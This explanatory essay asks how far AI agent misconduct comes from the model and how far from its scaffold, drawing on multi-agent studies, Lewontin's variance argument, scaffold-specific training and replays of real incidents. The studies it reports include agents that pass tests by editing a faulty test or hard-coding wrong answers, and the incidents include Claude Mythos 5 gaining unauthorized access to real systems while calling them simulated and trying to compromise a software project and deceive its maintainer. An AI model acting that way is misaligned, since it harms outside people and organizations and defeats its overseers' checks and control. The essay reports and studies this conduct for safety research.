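In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) separated the effects of model and persona in 214 simulations of a social network. Each simulation had 20 to 40 agents, with personas based on real Moltbook accounts, and used two to four models. The researchers rotated the models among groups of personas from one run to the next.

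Some models attracted more comments than others, whatever the persona. Posts by agents on gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94 percent of the two- and three-model runs that included it. The same personas received 23 percent fewer comments per post on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how much of the variance in comments per post each factor explained.

| Models in the network | Model (%) | Persona (%) |
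|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Three | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| Four | 31.7 | 5.6 |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that a model's effect grows as more models join the network. Part of the increase comes from which models they combined. All the four-model networks included both the most and least popular models, while only one of the ten possible pairs did. The wider spread in popularity in the four-model networks would by itself raise the model's share.

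The comments an agent receives come from other agents, so the result shows that an agent's model can affect how its neighbors treat it. That treatment could in turn affect the agent's own conduct, but the study didn't measure violence or dishonesty.

### Assigning the neighbor at random

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) directly tested whether a neighbor affects an agent's misconduct. The study put 1,260 agents into teams of three, and each team ran on one of seven models. Each agent had a programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies leap years, while one test wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the faulty test or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that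 one case.

The researchers controlled a fourth teammate, which either posted that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", posted that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. In research on people, subjects choose their friends and may choose ones who already behave as they do. Assigning the teammate at random avoids this problem.

When their teammate was silent, 62.9 percent of agents cheated, compared with 66.2 percent when the teammate cheated and 55.7 percent when it was honest. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent called cheating normal if their teammate had cheated, compared with 3.4 percent if it was silent.

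These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Ozer and colleagues report that the teammate affected only models whose behavior was not already fixed. In their earlier study of the same tasks and models, two models never cheated and one always did. If those three behaved just as consistently here, the average effects on the other four would be about 6 points for the cheating teammate and 13 for the honest one. The choice of model can therefore matter far more than a single message from a teammate, though the message still affects models that cheat only some of the time.

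Agents can also learn from a neighbor's example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents could see other agents' graded work, and they copied cheats that an automatic check had accepted. Cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor through networks of 256 agents. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and one sentence explaining how acceptance worked led some agents to cheat with no examples to copy. The agents may have been learning what would pass the check, or how to write the code, as much as following a group norm.

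Good behavior can spread too, though it can be hard to tell whether the other agents or an authority caused it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes games in which agents choose how many tokens to contribute to their group. Qwen agents contributed nothing useful when grouped only with each other, but cooperated 100 percent of the time when grouped with four cooperative models and an elected manager. The other agents don't fully explain this change, because Grok and Qwen, which both defected on their own, reached 88 percent cooperation together when they had an elected manager. But the other agents seem to matter as well, since four Claude agents kept cooperation at 99.5 percent with one Qwen agent in the group. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so they were responding to what the others did, not to which models they were.

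Some neighbors may also have more influence than others. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), 24 agents interacted until they agreed on a label. One population had eight agents each on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and each model's agents started with memories full of a different label. In the trials the paper illustrates, the group settled on the largest model's label. Agreeing on an arbitrary label is easier than changing a neighbor's mind about theft, but if influence is similarly uneven elsewhere, the number of well-behaved agents in a population won't be enough to predict how the rest will act.

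## Can a share of variance say what caused a particular act?

All these studies compare how often agents do something over many runs, but someone investigating an incident has a single act to explain. If models account for 80 percent of the variance in harmful actions, it doesn't follow that the model supplied 80 percent of the cause of each one. Investigators may make this mistake, and biologists have long had to guard against it when studying genes and environments.

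*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), which the geneticist Richard Lewontin first published in 1974, uses building a wall as an example. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one of them only makes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit, because the wall needs both. It is equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Researchers therefore ask how much of the variation in height among people is associated with differences in their genes. That question has an answer, but Lewontin objected that people then treat it as the answer to how much of one man's height comes from his genes.

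### An email that needs two causes

Suppose an agent sends a harmful email in 80 percent of runs when it uses model A and its scaffold includes an email tool, and never otherwise.

| | No email tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 80% |
| Model B | 0% | 0% |

In this table, the effects of the model, the scaffold and the interaction are each 20 points up or down. Each effect therefore has a variance of 20², or 400, a third of the total of 1,200.

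For any one email that the agent sent, replacing the model with model B or removing the tool would have prevented the whole email, so it makes no sense to say that the model and the tool each caused a third of it. The interaction is also not a third ingredient that someone could remove separately.

If nine out of ten agents have the tool and the models remain equally common, the model's share rises to 82 percent, while the scaffold and the interaction get 9 percent each. If every agent has the tool, the model's share is 100 percent. The four rates in the table are the same in each case, and removing the tool would still prevent every email. Lewontin makes the same point about heritability, the share of variance that is associated with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 100 percent in one population and still change completely when the environment changes, which is why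 inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated.

Holding one factor constant can even increase the variance. If every agent in the example gets the tool, the rates are 80 and 0 percent, and their variance is 1,600 instead of 1,200. The scaffold no longer varies, but the difference between the models now shows in every run.

A cause that all the models share contributes nothing to the variance. If model B also sent the email in 80 percent of runs with the tool, the model's share would be zero and the scaffold's would be 100 percent. But both models might send it only because their developers trained them to put finishing tasks above almost everything else, and a model without that training might never send it. Researchers can't discover this by comparing A with B, no matter how many runs they do.

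### What the shares are good for

Variance shares can still help with prediction and choice. In the first version of the example, a company that doesn't know which half of its agents will get the email tool can expect harmful emails in 40 percent of runs with model A and none with model B. The average difference between the models is what the company needs to know, as long as its agents resemble those in the study.

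Lewontin accepted a similar use in genetics, for predicting how quickly selection will change a population. He also allowed that the analysis describes causes more generally in one case, when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, because then it doesn't matter which environments the study included. The small interactions on coding leaderboards suggest that success at coding sometimes comes fairly close to this case. But Lewontin warned that a study covering a narrow range of environments usually underestimates the interaction over the whole range, so a small interaction among today's popular scaffolds is weak evidence that the interaction would also be small with an unusual scaffold.

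Lewontin concluded that, in human genetics, the simple analysis had "no use at all". That is too harsh for agents, because researchers can run the same model in as many scaffolds as they can afford, whereas nobody can raise the same person in many environments. The result is what Lewontin called a norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination. Anyone can use the email table to calculate the shares for any mix of agents, but nobody can tell from "a third each" which combination is dangerous.

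Even a complete table may not identify the feature that matters. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring statistical effects with measurable factors, which makes getting from one to the other look easier than it is. The email example has this problem too, because it states from the start that the scaffolds differ in one tool. Two real scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, and someone would have to change these one at a time to find the cause.

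### Models that learned inside a scaffold

The analysis treats the model and the scaffold as separate parts, but training can adapt the model to a particular scaffold. Developers increasingly train a model by having it attempt tasks inside a scaffold and adjusting its weights to make successful behavior more likely. Some of what the model learns may then be specific to that scaffold.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways a model can depend on a particular scaffold. The model may get used to one format for tool calls and make more errors when the format changes. It may depend on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier steps. It may also rely on the scaffold to signal when to reflect or stop, and plan poorly in a scaffold that doesn't.

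*OpenForgeRL* (2026) measured the overall effect by training two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with the same tasks and methods, one in the ZeroClaw scaffold and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the ClawEval benchmark.

| Scaffolds used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
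| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Some of this difference is due to the lower starting scores in OpenClaw and Codex. The score rose by 42 percent in ZeroClaw, 29 percent in OpenClaw and 38 percent in Codex, so the skills carried over better than it appears from the points alone. The last row is stronger evidence that the skills are tied to the scaffold used in training. Adding the other two scaffolds to the training raised the score by another 15.7 points in Codex but only 2.5 in ZeroClaw.

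Swapping scaffolds therefore doesn't remove all of the old scaffold's influence, because some of it is now in the model's weights. If an agent succeeds in Codex because its model was trained there, it is reasonable to credit the model, but that credit includes the scaffold's earlier effect on training. When a company offers a model only in the scaffold it was trained in, outsiders can't measure this effect.

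Some developers try to make models less dependent on a particular scaffold by training them in many. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses small scaffolds with interchangeable parts, because the parts of commercial scaffolds depend on one another too much to vary one at a time. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests models on combinations of parts that were absent from training and on complete outside products. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its training method kept its advantage over alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although its model scored lower in both than in its home scaffold. Varied training seems to help without making the scaffold irrelevant.

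### Replaying a misconfigured test

To explain a particular act without dividing up variance, researchers can return to a point just before it, change one thing, and let the agent continue from there many times. If the act happens less often, the change made a difference at that point.

Anthropic used this method in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

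In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly describing them as simulated in its written reasoning. When researchers showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier history, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. So the model could recognize the signs but seldom did so during the task.

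The researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the same route, though in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

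A reminder to leave other systems alone also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before its next step, and in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In another of the incidents, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it kept interacting with the company's system in replays.

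| What the researchers added | Replays in which it continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, most of the remaining interactions only read information. Out of every 100 replays, about 69 continue without the notice and 23 with it, so the notice must prevent at least 46 of the original 69. If Opus 4.7 continued in a particular run without the notice, there was at least a two-thirds chance that the notice would have stopped it. The replays can't show whether that particular run would have continued anyway.

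One run can also make a model look more cautious than it is. In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Putting another model in the same position

Researchers can also keep the history and replace the model. At the decisive point in the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of its replays, and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of its replays. But at a similar point in the research model's incident, Mythos 5 held back in about 38 percent of replays and Opus 5 almost never did. Ranking models by replaying a single incident is therefore risky.

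These replays covered only one turn, and the replacement model continued from a history that another model had written. Opus 5 might never have reached the same point if it had worked from the start. To test that, researchers have to rerun the whole task, which lets the surroundings diverge too.

Anthropic also repeated part of the training, starting from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through and adding more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the retrained model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Some of the behavior attributed to the model in a replay therefore depends on a decision about its training.

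The training environments may also have contributed. Many of them contain imitation websites, and Anthropic suggests that its models may have become too ready to assume that they are in a simulation. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless or dishonest actions and justified them by saying that its surroundings were simulated, as they were in training. However, this behavior became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

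### When the agent knows the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident from July 2026. During one of its security tests, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately and turned off the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

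Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether the model attacked because it lacked information. They took a summary of the agent's history up to the attack, like those that scaffolds use on long tasks, and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The agent continued from this summary for up to 50 turns, while another program imitated the outside world so that nobody could be harmed.

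The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays where the summary included all 16 statements. About four statements were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would cause harm and was outside the task. So a lack of evidence that the maintainer was real doesn't explain why the attack continued.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They rightly worry that an explicit prohibition sometimes failed. But the prohibition prevented the attack in the other 22 replays, while information alone had prevented none, so the missing instruction made a large difference.

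These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by the same route. The incidents differed, and so did the position of the added text. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary that the agent then worked from for many turns. Since reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, position may explain part of the difference. A replay with the same text in both positions could test this.

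AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was isolated. The table shows how often each model tried to carry out the final step of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the final step (%) | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
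| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than it did, whereas the rate rose with each new OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 attacked at the same rate, apparently for different reasons. If obstacles in the environment stopped GPT-5.5, an easier exercise might raise its rate without any change in the model.

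The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned one much more often. The newer models may be more careful in general, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning described the results of its tool calls as fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if it had treated the targets as real. Changing the model can change how the agent interprets its situation, even when the exercises are identical.

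### Cause and responsibility

These investigations can show which changes would probably have prevented an act, but not who had a duty to make them. Anthropic calls the configuration error in its incidents the "proximate cause" and believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. It also holds that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. The two positions are compatible because more than one change can be enough to prevent the same act. Removing either the tool or the model, for example, would have stopped the harmful email.

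AISI's set-up also contributed to its incident. Cyber Daily reports that AISI acknowledged a configuration mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

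Responsibility depends on what each party could foresee, what it controlled and what it owed to outsiders. When Anthropic left the early alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, it had little evidence that they would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It now considers the decision a mistake. How much blame it deserves depends partly on how reasonable the decision was at the time, which replaying the model can't establish. A developer and a tester can also both have had a full duty to prevent the same act, so their shares of responsibility, like their causal contributions, need not add up to 100 percent.

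Lewontin describes a case in which a variance share would lead someone to blame the wrong cause. Genes affect skin color, so if employers discriminate by skin color, genes also affect income. Economic success would then count as partly heritable, even though the employers are at fault.
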